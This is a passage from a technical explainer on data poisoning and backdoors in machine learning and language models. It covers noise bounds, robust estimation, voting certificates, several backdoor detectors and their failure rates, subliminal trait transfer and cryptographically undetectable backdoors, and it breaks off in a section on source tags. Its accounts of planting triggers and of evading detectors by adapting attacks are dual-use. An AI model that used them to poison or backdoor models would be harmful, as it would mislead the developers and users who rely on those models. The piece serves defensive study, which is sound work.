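The right model depends on how the data arrive. A dishonest annotator who labels a random share of the emails fits malicious label noise. Someone who posts comments on web pages can add text but can't remove anyone else's, which is closer to Huber contamination or malicious noise. The choice between those two matters little, because *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that if the learner can collect more data, adversaries who only add examples gain essentially nothing from seeing the data first. An adversary who can suppress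 particular examples, as Fashion Nova allegedly did with reviews, calls for the nasty noise model, because the other models don't let the adversary choose which honest examples disappear.

### The Kearns–Li bound

Learners tolerate far less malicious noise than label noise. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the corruption rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.76%. The proof that Diochnos gives can be told with an email filter:

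1. Suppose 95% of emails are personal letters and 5% are newsletters. The user certainly wants the letters, but may or may not want the newsletters. A filter that gets newsletters wrong has an error of 5%, so the learner must find out which hypothesis is true.
2. Whenever the adversary gets to replace an email, it submits a newsletter with the wrong label.
3. Out of 10,000 emails, the adversary replaces about 476. Of the remaining 9,524 honest emails, 5% are newsletters with the right label, which is another 476.
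4. The learner therefore sees 9,048 letters labelled "wanted", 476 newsletters labelled "wanted" and 476 labelled "unwanted". It would see the same thing if the other hypothesis were true.
5. A learner that reaches the right answer 90% of the time under one hypothesis will reach the wrong answer 90% of the time under the other. More data won't help, because the proportions stay the same.

If the corruption rate is above the limit, the adversary can submit honest emails with its spare turns, and the argument still works.

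The adversary succeeds by concentrating on a rare kind of input. If it could only relabel a random 4.76% of the emails, it would relabel only about 4.76% of the newsletters, so most of them would still have the right label. The bound also assumes the worst case. If newsletters resemble other emails that the adversary hasn't touched, the learner can use those as evidence. One newsletter label from an independent channel, such as asking the user, would settle how newsletters should be labeled.

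An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt (nasty noise) needs only about half as many as one who can corrupt only a random selection (malicious noise). For example, they can relabel 250 of the 500 newsletters in a clean set of 10,000, which is 2.5% of the data. At corruption rate η, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*). These limits apply to learners whose rules always give the same answer to the same input, and learners that randomise can do somewhat better.

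Diochnos gives a similar example with a richer set of rules. An adversary who flips just over 2.5% of the labels can force a best-fit learner into an error of at least 5%, although the same learner could tolerate nearly 50% of labels flipped at random.

### Means, medians and trimming

Similar limits apply to a learner that estimates a quantity. An adversary that plants 10% of a set of temperature readings can move the mean as far as it likes. Planting readings 50 standard deviations too high raises the mean by 5 standard deviations, and planting them 500 too high raises it by 50.

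The median is much harder to move. The adversary does best by planting all its readings on one side, say above every honest reading. The median of the whole set has half of all readings below it, so it has 50/90, or 55.6%, of the honest readings below it. If honest readings follow a normal distribution, that point is only 0.14 standard deviations above their centre. The general formula is

worst shift = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − η)))

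where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The worst shift is 0.32 at a corruption rate of 20% and 0.97 at 40%, and there is no limit at 50%. Peter Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case shift of any estimator that moves along with the data, as Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, recount.

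An adversary who can choose which readings to replace can do more harm by replacing the lowest ones. With 10% corruption, the median moves to the 60th percentile of the original readings, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives general versions of both limits.

Collecting more readings doesn't remove this error if the adversary's share stays the same. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) reports that the squared error of the median is of order σ²(1/n + η²), where σ is the standard deviation, n is the number of readings, and η is the fraction that is corrupted. At 10% corruption, the two terms are equal at 100 readings, and adding more readings after that helps less and less.

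The median has drawbacks even when no data are corrupted. With normally distributed data, it needs about 57% more readings than the mean to be equally precise. When the data are skewed, as with incomes, it also estimates a different quantity from the mean.

*Trimming* is a compromise in which the learner discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. If the learner trims 10% from each end and the adversary plants 10% of the readings, the worst shift is about 0.21 standard deviations. But if the learner trims only 5% from each end, half of the planted readings can remain, and the adversary can again move the average without limit. The learner therefore needs a good upper bound on the corruption rate.

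### Why many dimensions make trimming harder

Suppose each example consists of 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest example is about 100 standard deviations from the centre (the square root of 10,000), because small deviations in each measurement add up. An adversary who controls 10% of the examples can place them all at that same distance in one direction. Trimming by distance can't distinguish them from honest examples, yet together they move the mean by 10 standard deviations.

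Taking the median of each measurement separately doesn't solve the problem. The adversary can shift each of the 10,000 medians by 0.14, which moves the overall estimate a Euclidean distance of 14.

*Tukey's median* is a better choice in theory. It is a point chosen so that even the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as much data as possible on the smaller side. In the setting that Adrover and Ruiz study, 10% contamination can move it by at most 0.28 standard deviations in two or more dimensions, although it fails completely at one-third contamination instead of one-half. Finding this point exactly is impractical in high dimensions.

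Practical methods look for directions in which the data are too spread out. In the example, the planted examples raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 900. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) describes a method called *soft outlier removal*, which gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. The total weight must be high enough to keep most of the data, and the weighted spread in every relevant direction must be no larger than honest data would produce.

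The method doesn't have to identify every planted example, because examples that an adaptive attacker moves closer to the centre to avoid notice do less harm. If the learner accepts up to twice the normal variance in any direction, an attacker who controls 10% of the examples can place them only about 3.3 standard deviations from the centre, which moves the mean by about a third of a standard deviation. The largest possible shift grows roughly with the square root of the corruption rate and doesn't depend on the number of measurements. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) finds the same square-root scaling for a related filtering algorithm.

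Classifiers have a similar problem with dimension. Kearns and Li's general analysis showed that an efficient learner could tolerate malicious noise at a rate of about ε/d, where ε is the target error and d is the number of features. With a target error of 5% and 10,000 features, that is about five examples in a million, far below the 4.76% limit. According to Shen, researchers first achieved a rate proportional to ε in 2017, for linear classifiers on data with a well-behaved distribution. Shen then proved that the same algorithm needs close to the minimum possible amount of data.

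### When nasty noise is harder than malicious noise

A learner with unlimited computing time can find the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Its error is then roughly proportional to the corruption rate under both malicious and nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues ask whether nasty noise is harder than malicious noise for learners that must run in a reasonable time.

Blanc and colleagues show how to convert a learner that tolerates malicious noise for every possible distribution of inputs into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate. A nasty adversary removes some honest examples and adds false ones. The original learner can already handle the additions, and the removals only change how common each kind of input is. If the original learner has error ε under malicious noise at corruption rate η, the converted learner has an error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. At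 a corruption rate of 1%, the best possible error under malicious noise is 1.01%. Converting a learner that achieves this gives an error of about 2%, which is close to the best possible under nasty noise.

By contrast, learners that rely on knowing the distribution of inputs can sometimes tolerate much more malicious noise than nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues construct tasks that make this ratio arbitrarily large for efficient learners. Their proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography also requires them.

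In this task, the labels on some inputs spell out a secret code word, with each bit repeated many times. The labels on the other inputs look random to anyone without the code word. A malicious adversary can't choose which honest examples disappear, so it can only add false copies of a bit next to the true ones. The learner then sees the same input with both labels and marks that bit as unknown. It can use the remaining bits to narrow the code word down to a short list and check each candidate against the other labels.

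A nasty adversary can replace all the true copies of a bit, so the learner has no sign that anything is wrong. The code words are mostly zeros, and the adversary changes the few ones to zeros. Every code word then looks the same, and no efficient learner can get even 51% of the labels right.

Each input in this setting has only one true label, so if two copies of an input have opposite labels, the adversary must have planted at least one of them. Many algorithms don't use this information. For example, if an algorithm counts the two labels as +1 and −1 and relies only on averages, the two copies cancel out.

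Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples. If such an algorithm tolerates 4% malicious noise, they can convert it into a learner that tolerates nearly 2% nasty noise on the same distribution. The conversion works because a malicious adversary can imitate each change a nasty one makes by planting two examples, one to cancel an honest example and one to replace it. They also show that the factor of two can't be improved in general, again assuming one-way functions exist.

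How much this matters in practice is unclear. Blanc and colleagues describe their task as artificial and leave open whether ignoring contradictions is ever a disadvantage in a natural task. Contradictions in real data can also arise without an adversary, since two honest owners may disagree about the same blender.

### Training on separate partitions and voting

The guarantees so far depend on the data having a convenient distribution or on the learner searching through all its rules, so they don't apply easily to neural networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence that works with any deterministic training procedure. It assigns each training example to one of many partitions, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. Each example's partition depends only on its own content, so adding one example can't move any others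 to a different partition.

A planted example can therefore change at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) states the resulting rule that an answer withstands k changes to the data if its margin is at least 2k + 1.

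Suppose 50 models classify a photo, and 31 vote for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for "fox". The answer withstands 9 planted examples, because switching nine votes from "cat" to "dog" would still leave "cat" ahead by 22 to 21. A tenth switch would put "dog" ahead by one vote. Levine and Feizi count editing an existing example as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the edited version may land in a different partition. The answer therefore withstands only 4 edits.

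The learner can calculate this *certificate* even if its data are already poisoned. If there are at most 9 planted examples, the certificate guarantees that the vote would have gone the same way without them.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer:

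| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | Not applicable |

More partitions allow a larger margin, but each model gets less data and makes more mistakes. With 1,000 partitions, the vote on CIFAR-10 is wrong more than half the time, so the last column has no value.

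Ghitu and Wicker extend the method to language models, which choose one token at a time. Because changing one token can change everything after it, and many changes are harmless rewordings, they also calculate how many changes to the training data an adversary would need to produce a particular harmful output. In the photo example, 10 planted examples could make the vote wrong, but it would take 16 to make the models answer "horse", which started with no votes.

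Ghitu and Wicker could certify a tool-using agent's choices against changes to up to 0.5% of its training data. In tests, partitioning and voting reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that many models have to run for every answer, which causes a delay that Ghitu and Wicker describe as an unsolved problem.

### Rare but useful examples

Voting works best when each model can learn the task from a small part of the data. Suppose 20 documents in a corpus of a million mention a certain fact. If a developer divides the corpus into 1,000 partitions and trains a model on each, at most 20 models will be trained on the fact, and the rest will have no data about it. With five partitions, each model would be trained on about four of the documents, but a majority vote among five models can withstand at most two corrupted votes.

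*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to answer a question accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. The intuition is that with more poison than this, any n examples the learner picks would probably include a poisoned one. The paper proves the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including memorising unrelated facts. If there are m equally common facts, the learner needs about m examples to come across a particular one, and poisoning about 1/m of the training set is enough to corrupt that fact.

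The conjecture implies that developers can improve a voting defence by finding ways to learn from less data. Wang and colleagues changed only how the models create altered copies of their training images, which doubled certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs without reducing accuracy.

### Why a bound on average error doesn't stop a backdoor

Learning theory usually defines error as an average. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) defines it as the probability that a rule is wrong on an input drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. A guarantee of at most 1% error therefore allows a model to be wrong on every input in any one group that makes up less than 1% of the total.

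A backdoor's trigger might appear in one ordinary input in a million. If the model misbehaves whenever it sees the trigger, its average error rises by only 0.0001 percentage points. But an attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every input they send, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs chosen this way.

The Kearns–Li argument also shows how little corrupted data such an attack can need. If one document in a million contains the trigger, an adversary can make the evidence about those documents useless by corrupting about one document in a million. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that means planting about 100. If the attacker invents the trigger, the number of planted documents doesn't have to grow with the corpus, as in the experiments with 250 planted documents.

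Certificates from voting are more useful here because they apply to individual inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that guarantees for each input can be averaged, but the average gives little information about any particular input. The learner also doesn't need to know the trigger, since it can calculate the margin for each input as it arrives. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these certificates protect against backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't have fooled models trained on clean data.

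However, the number of planted examples has to be small compared with the number of models. To withstand 250 planted documents, an answer needs a margin of at least 501 votes. A developer would therefore have to train at least 501 separate models, each on about 0.2% of the corpus, and with only 501, all of them would have to agree.

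## Finding examples planted to cause a particular update

A developer who could find the planted examples could delete them and train one model as usual, instead of training hundreds of models that vote. Many detectors are meant to find these examples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that none of them can work without assumptions about what clean data look like or what the attacker will do.

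Researchers pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the result tended to label photos of other things "cat" when a hat was added to them. The hat works as a trigger even though every planted example is a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, which an honest photographer could have taken.

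An attacker may not need to plant anything. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary classifier trained on the original ImageNet data label it "tennis ball". This is a backdoor by most definitions, but nobody put it there. A planted backdoor differs in who added the examples and why, and the images don't contain that information.

Robust statistics avoids this problem by making assumptions about how the honest data is distributed. To use the filters for estimating high-dimensional averages, for example, one must know how much honest examples should vary in each direction. Nobody has a comparable description of all photographs or all web text.

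Natural triggers like the tennis ball are common, so finding a working trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 natural triggers in 56 models that had no planted training data. In one classifier of film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the verdict on 90% of test reviews. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315. An attacker can exploit both natural and planted triggers, so a developer who only wants a safe model should worry about both.

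### Separation inside the model

As a neural network processes an example, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that represent the example. One family of detectors records the activations for every training example with a given label, then looks for a group that stands apart, either because it forms a separate cluster or because it makes the activations spread too much along one direction.

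These detectors assume that the network represents planted examples differently from clean ones. This is plausible when an attacker adds a red square to a photo of a horse and labels it "dog", because the network has to rely on the square to predict that label. But Khaddaj and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers who knew about this kind of defence designed planted examples whose representations didn't separate from those of clean examples.

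For language models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports encouraging results. It studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, and finds internal features that distinguish prompts with the trigger from control prompts almost perfectly. But features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the switch, so disabling them may leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which a developer searching for an unknown backdoor can't do.

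In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested whether responses with planted content look unusual inside the model. Across 9,720 responses from poisoned models, their measure ranked a response with planted content above one without it 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Influence on the model's behaviour

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so researchers approximate the effect with a formula:

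I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output the developer wants to explain, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L is the direction of parameter change that would raise that error fastest. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained parameters. A large positive score means removing z would make the model noticeably worse at producing z′.

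The approximation works well for simple learners. Suppose a learner averages 100 temperature readings and gets 20 degrees, and one of the readings is 70. The approximation predicts that removing this reading would lower the average by (70 − 20)/100, or 0.5 degrees, and the actual drop is 0.505 degrees.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence – of What?* that the formula assumes the model has reached a true minimum of its training error, which neural networks rarely do. The effect of removing one example also depends heavily on random choices during training, and scores for single examples can miss the effect of a group. If 250 documents all teach the same backdoor, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each could get a low score.

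Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. They checked whether three versions of the method could pick out those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or construction. In earlier work that the paper reviews, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time.

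Detecting planted examples by their influence relies on them affecting the model more than honest examples do. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test in which planted instructions made a model more negative about Joe Biden. Ranking the training data by its influence on answers about Biden put more than 60% of the planted instructions in the top fifth, compared with 44% for an earlier method and 20% for a random order. This kind of detection also requires a specific behaviour to trace back to the data, so a developer would have to suspect the answers about Biden before running this test.

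In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) use a more general target. They study models that learn to summarise articles from pairs of documents and summaries. Their attacker rewrites some summaries to reverse the sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a stereotype. The detector averages each pair's influence over 1,000 clean documents and shortlists the top 20%. It then flags any shortlisted pair that fails a check for one of the four kinds of tampering.

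When 10% of the data were planted, the shortlist contained 71–86% of the planted pairs, depending on the model and the attack. After the checks, 86–96% of the flagged pairs were planted. The paper also reports that the detector caught 84–94% of planted pairs. This is presumably a share of those on the shortlist, because the shortlist had already missed 14–29% of all planted pairs. If so, for reversed sentiment in the model BART-Large, the detector would have caught 93% of the 86% on the shortlist, or 80% of all planted pairs.

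Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an attacker who knew that the detector looks for high influence and spread the planted pairs evenly across high, medium and low influence. The reported catch rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. They measured recovery on test documents that they hadn't used to set thresholds, but they designed the four checks to match the four attacks, so the results are weak evidence about any other attack. The method also needs clean documents. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a developer who has none could use low-influence training pairs instead, but this attacker would have put a third of the planted pairs in that group.

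### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attacker's own goal, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples that have some feature, when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The feature's *strength* is the change from one more supporting example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

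A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because one more photo of it greatly improves the model's performance on that breed, whereas grass is a weak feature. A backdoor has to be strong at some number k of planted examples, because performance on triggered examples must rise from low with none of them to high with all of them. A natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so the developer would have at least as much reason to worry about it.

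To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how the presence of each image affected the predictions for every other image. They searched for groups of images that most strongly supported one another and deleted the 10% of images that appeared in such groups most often (20% for one attack with many planted images). They then trained a new model and tested it on images containing the trigger:

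| Labels on planted images, and their share of the data | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong, 5% | 13% | 13% | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Correct, 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct, 10% (a different method) | 52% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both try to separate planted examples from honest ones using the model's internal representations, and they failed against the attacks with wrong labels. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that planted examples don't help a model classify honest ones, but correctly labelled planted images can help. Deleting the strongest feature worked in all eight of the paper's settings, but it reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

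The assumption failed at first for the attack with 5% wrong labels. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 planted images, which was more than the backdoor needed. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% fixed this, but the researchers found the problem by looking at images they knew to be planted. An attacker could therefore hide from this detector by planting more examples than the attack requires. The attacks were also standard ones that nobody had adapted to evade the detector. Training 100,000 large language models is also infeasible.

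### Tests of the trained model

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't get its training data, but can still test the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that relies on backdoored models having memorised their planted examples. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite planted examples, including the trigger.
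2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts, and rank the strings by three signs of a trigger: the model's answers change, its output becomes more predictable, and it makes little use of the string when it processes the rest of the prompt.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates produces suspicious behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence after the trigger, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step uses one measure designed for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a different kind of backdoor might need a new measure.

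Bullwinkel and colleagues assume a fixed trigger. They acknowledge that an attacker could use one that depends on context, or train the model to ignore near misses, but they didn't test either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are meanings rather than strings, such as the year being 2028. Even though they assumed that the defender knows the planted behaviour, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

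A whole task can also act as the trigger. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 honest examples each, plus 10, 30 or 50 planted ones that inserted chosen content into a single task. One model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its short poems. Bullwinkel's scanner flagged none of the 18 models of this kind that Sun and colleagues tested it on.

Their own audit compares the fine-tuned model with the original. It picks, from a list of 141 tasks, the three on which the two models' next-word predictions differ most. It then looks for a word or phrase that is common in the fine-tuned model's responses and absent from the original's, and raises an alarm if that word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses.

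The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. Many of the attacks had barely worked, and the audit caught 45 of the 53 that put the planted content into at least 60% of responses. This success is partly a result of using the same 60% threshold to define both a successful attack and an alarm. The audit wrongly flagged one of the 30 clean models, which had picked up the phrase "make sure" during fine-tuning. The same audit, unchanged, identified the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen2.5 models. Access to the models' internal states didn't help. Ranking tasks by changes in those states put the right one in the top three for 25 of the Llama models, while ranking them by changes in next-word predictions did so for 73.

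The audit depends on having the right task on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the audit cleared 100 of the 108 poisoned models. It also missed a model that mentioned birds in 92% of its poems, because the original model writes about birds too. To test adaptive attackers, they trained 12 models to vary the wording of the planted content. This weakened every attack, and the audit caught the two that still succeeded. But an earlier attack that rotated between five names for the same thing succeeded without any one name reaching 60%.

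### Traits that leave no trace in the text

Inspecting training examples can't help if they contain nothing suspicious. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model by training on text the teacher wrote, even when the text is unrelated to that preference. The evidence comes mostly from students and teachers that share a base model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) finds the effect in faithful paraphrases. Paraphrases from a teacher that liked dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The paper suggests that developers may do better to track which model wrote the data and test that model directly.

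Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, search for the trait in the student's parameters instead. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how each dataset changes the parameters. Different tasks teach different skills to different degrees, while the trait should cause nearly the same change every time. The estimate of the trait's direction is

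û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how the changes vary between datasets. For example, suppose that the average change is 10 in the direction of some skill, with a variance of 25, and 1 in the direction of the trait, with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the formula divides each average by its variance, giving 0.4 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

Exaggerating the change in this direction makes the trait appear in the model's answers to unrelated questions, where a person can recognise it. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without specifying in advance what to look for. But the method returns a direction even when there is no trait, and it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher.

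It also misses traits that some datasets transmit much more strongly than others. Egan and colleagues consider this largely harmless, because such a trait wouldn't appear reliably in the student. That is reasonable for general preferences but not for backdoors, which attackers want to appear only rarely.

### What a low base rate does to a good detector

Planted examples made up 10% of the data in the main summarisation results and 1–5% in the audit of Llama models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* showed experimentally that the number an attacker needs barely grows with the corpus, so planted examples can be far rarer in pretraining data.

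Suppose that 250 of the 100 million documents in a corpus are planted, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 238 planted documents and 100,000 others, so only 0.24% of the flagged documents are planted. A flag multiplies the odds that a document is planted by 950, but those odds start at 1 to 400,000.

The same arithmetic applies to Thota and Nilizadeh's detector. In a test where a tenth of the data were planted, 89.2% of the pairs it flagged were planted, so it was about 74 times as likely to flag a planted pair as a clean one. At that ratio, if 250 documents in 100 million were planted, only about one flag in 5,400 would be right.

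Reviewing 100,000 documents at one minute each would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, and the reviewer might still fail to recognise a planted document. For half of the detector's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 2.4 of every million legitimate documents.

Deleting every flagged document may be more practical than reviewing them all. The developer would lose 0.1% of the corpus and leave 12 or 13 planted documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments. A detector can therefore help clean a corpus even when a flag is very weak evidence that a particular document was planted.

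The deleted 0.1% won't be a random sample, though, and may include much of the corpus's text in rare languages or on specialist subjects. An attacker could also plant 5,000 documents so that 250 get through, or find a kind of document that the detector misses more than 5% of the time.

A second detector could reduce the number of false alarms. The table assumes that both detectors have the same error rates and that the developer acts only when both flag a document:

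| | Planted documents flagged | Honest documents flagged | Planted share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 238 | 100,000 | 0.24% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 226 | 100 | 69% |
| Two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 226 | 10,000 | 2.2% |
| Two detectors that share all their false alarms | 226 | 100,000 | 0.23% |

Two detectors that react to odd text will probably share many false alarms, so it is better to combine different kinds of signals, such as unusual influence and a record of who posted the document. An adaptive attacker can still design documents to pass both tests.

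Developers can also examine flagged documents in groups, because planted documents usually cause an update in combination. If 238 of the flagged documents contain the same strange phrase and almost no others do, a reviewer can judge them all at once. An attacker can make this harder by varying the wording.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can find a tiny change to any loan application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that will get the application approved.

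One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the two models differ.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which holds even when the tester can see the model's parameters and all of its training data. It covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but where the procedure calls for random numbers, it chooses numbers that only appear random. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are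 intractable, such as certain lattice problems. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), which extends this theory, describes the stronger result as limited to "some restricted cases".

A malicious trainer has much more power than a malicious supplier of data. The trainer can write a signature check into the model or choose its random numbers. Someone who plants comments on web pages can do neither and has to get an honest training procedure to learn the backdoor from examples.

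Goldwasser and colleagues think that someone with full access could probably detect backdoors planted through data, and cite spectral signatures as the reason. They don't prove this, and spectral signatures did badly in several of the tests by Khaddaj and colleagues. So the cryptographic result doesn't show that planted documents are undetectable, but nobody has proved that a developer can always find them.

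The bank could try to protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company ran the training correctly. This suits a company that provides only computing power, but is much harder to arrange with one that also provides expertise. Training the model a little further may not help, because the signature backdoor can be made to survive it. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt small planted changes, but the bank must know roughly how large they are, and a company that expects the noise can plan for it.

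### Judging a claimed detector

A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on details of the attacks its designers tried. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied how intensively models trained on planted data, for example by changing the number of passes and the share of planted examples. On one dataset, a detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

The best evidence therefore comes from attackers who know the detector and try to break its assumption, and it matters what they lose by doing so. Varying the wording weakened all 12 adapted attacks that Sun and colleagues tested, which is reassuring. But an attacker might lose nothing by choosing a task outside the list of 141.

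How the designers set the threshold is also worth checking. Thota and Nilizadeh's second test, for finished models, measures how sensitive summaries are to small changes in an article's opening sentences. Clean models scored 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and poisoned ones averaged at least 8.1, even when the attacker adapted. The paper's stated threshold is two standard deviations above the clean average, or 6.0, but the experiments used 7.5. About 1 clean model in 20 scored above 6.0, so the reported absence of false alarms depends on the higher threshold.

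False alarms matter even more when few models are poisoned. Suppose that one in 1,000 models on a download site carries a successful attack of the kind Sun and colleagues studied. If the audit flags 45 in 53 of those models and 1 in 30 clean models, as it did in their study, only about 2.5% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

A negative result is weaker evidence that a model is clean when the detector covers fewer of the likely attacks. If a buyer initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of being poisoned, passing this audit should lower that to about 1.7% if every attacker uses a method the audit was built to catch. If half of them use methods it can't detect, the chance falls only to about 6%.

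## Training a model to weigh its sources

A developer who can't find the planted documents in a corpus may still know where each document came from. If a model could learn which sources are reliable, text planted in an unreliable source would do less harm even if it got past the filters. But developers usually discard the source information. As Ahdritz and Kleiman point out, pretraining text comes without its source, so a model has to tell an encyclopedia from a forum mainly by style.

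Models also do badly at weighing the sources in their prompts. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models barely updated more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. Models might learn to weigh sources better during training, because a large corpus contains a lot of evidence about which sources turn out to be right. The usual proposal is to label each training example with a *source tag* that gives its origin or quality.

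### Learning which tags to believe

The clearest evidence that a model can learn to trust a tag comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about famous people, with a random string in place of each name. Separate training examples defined the strings. One might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, for example, while a question elsewhere asked what xyz did and gave the answer "queen". Each definition began with a tag, which was also a random string. The training had two stages:

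1. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with another tag never did. A definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about abc described someone else.
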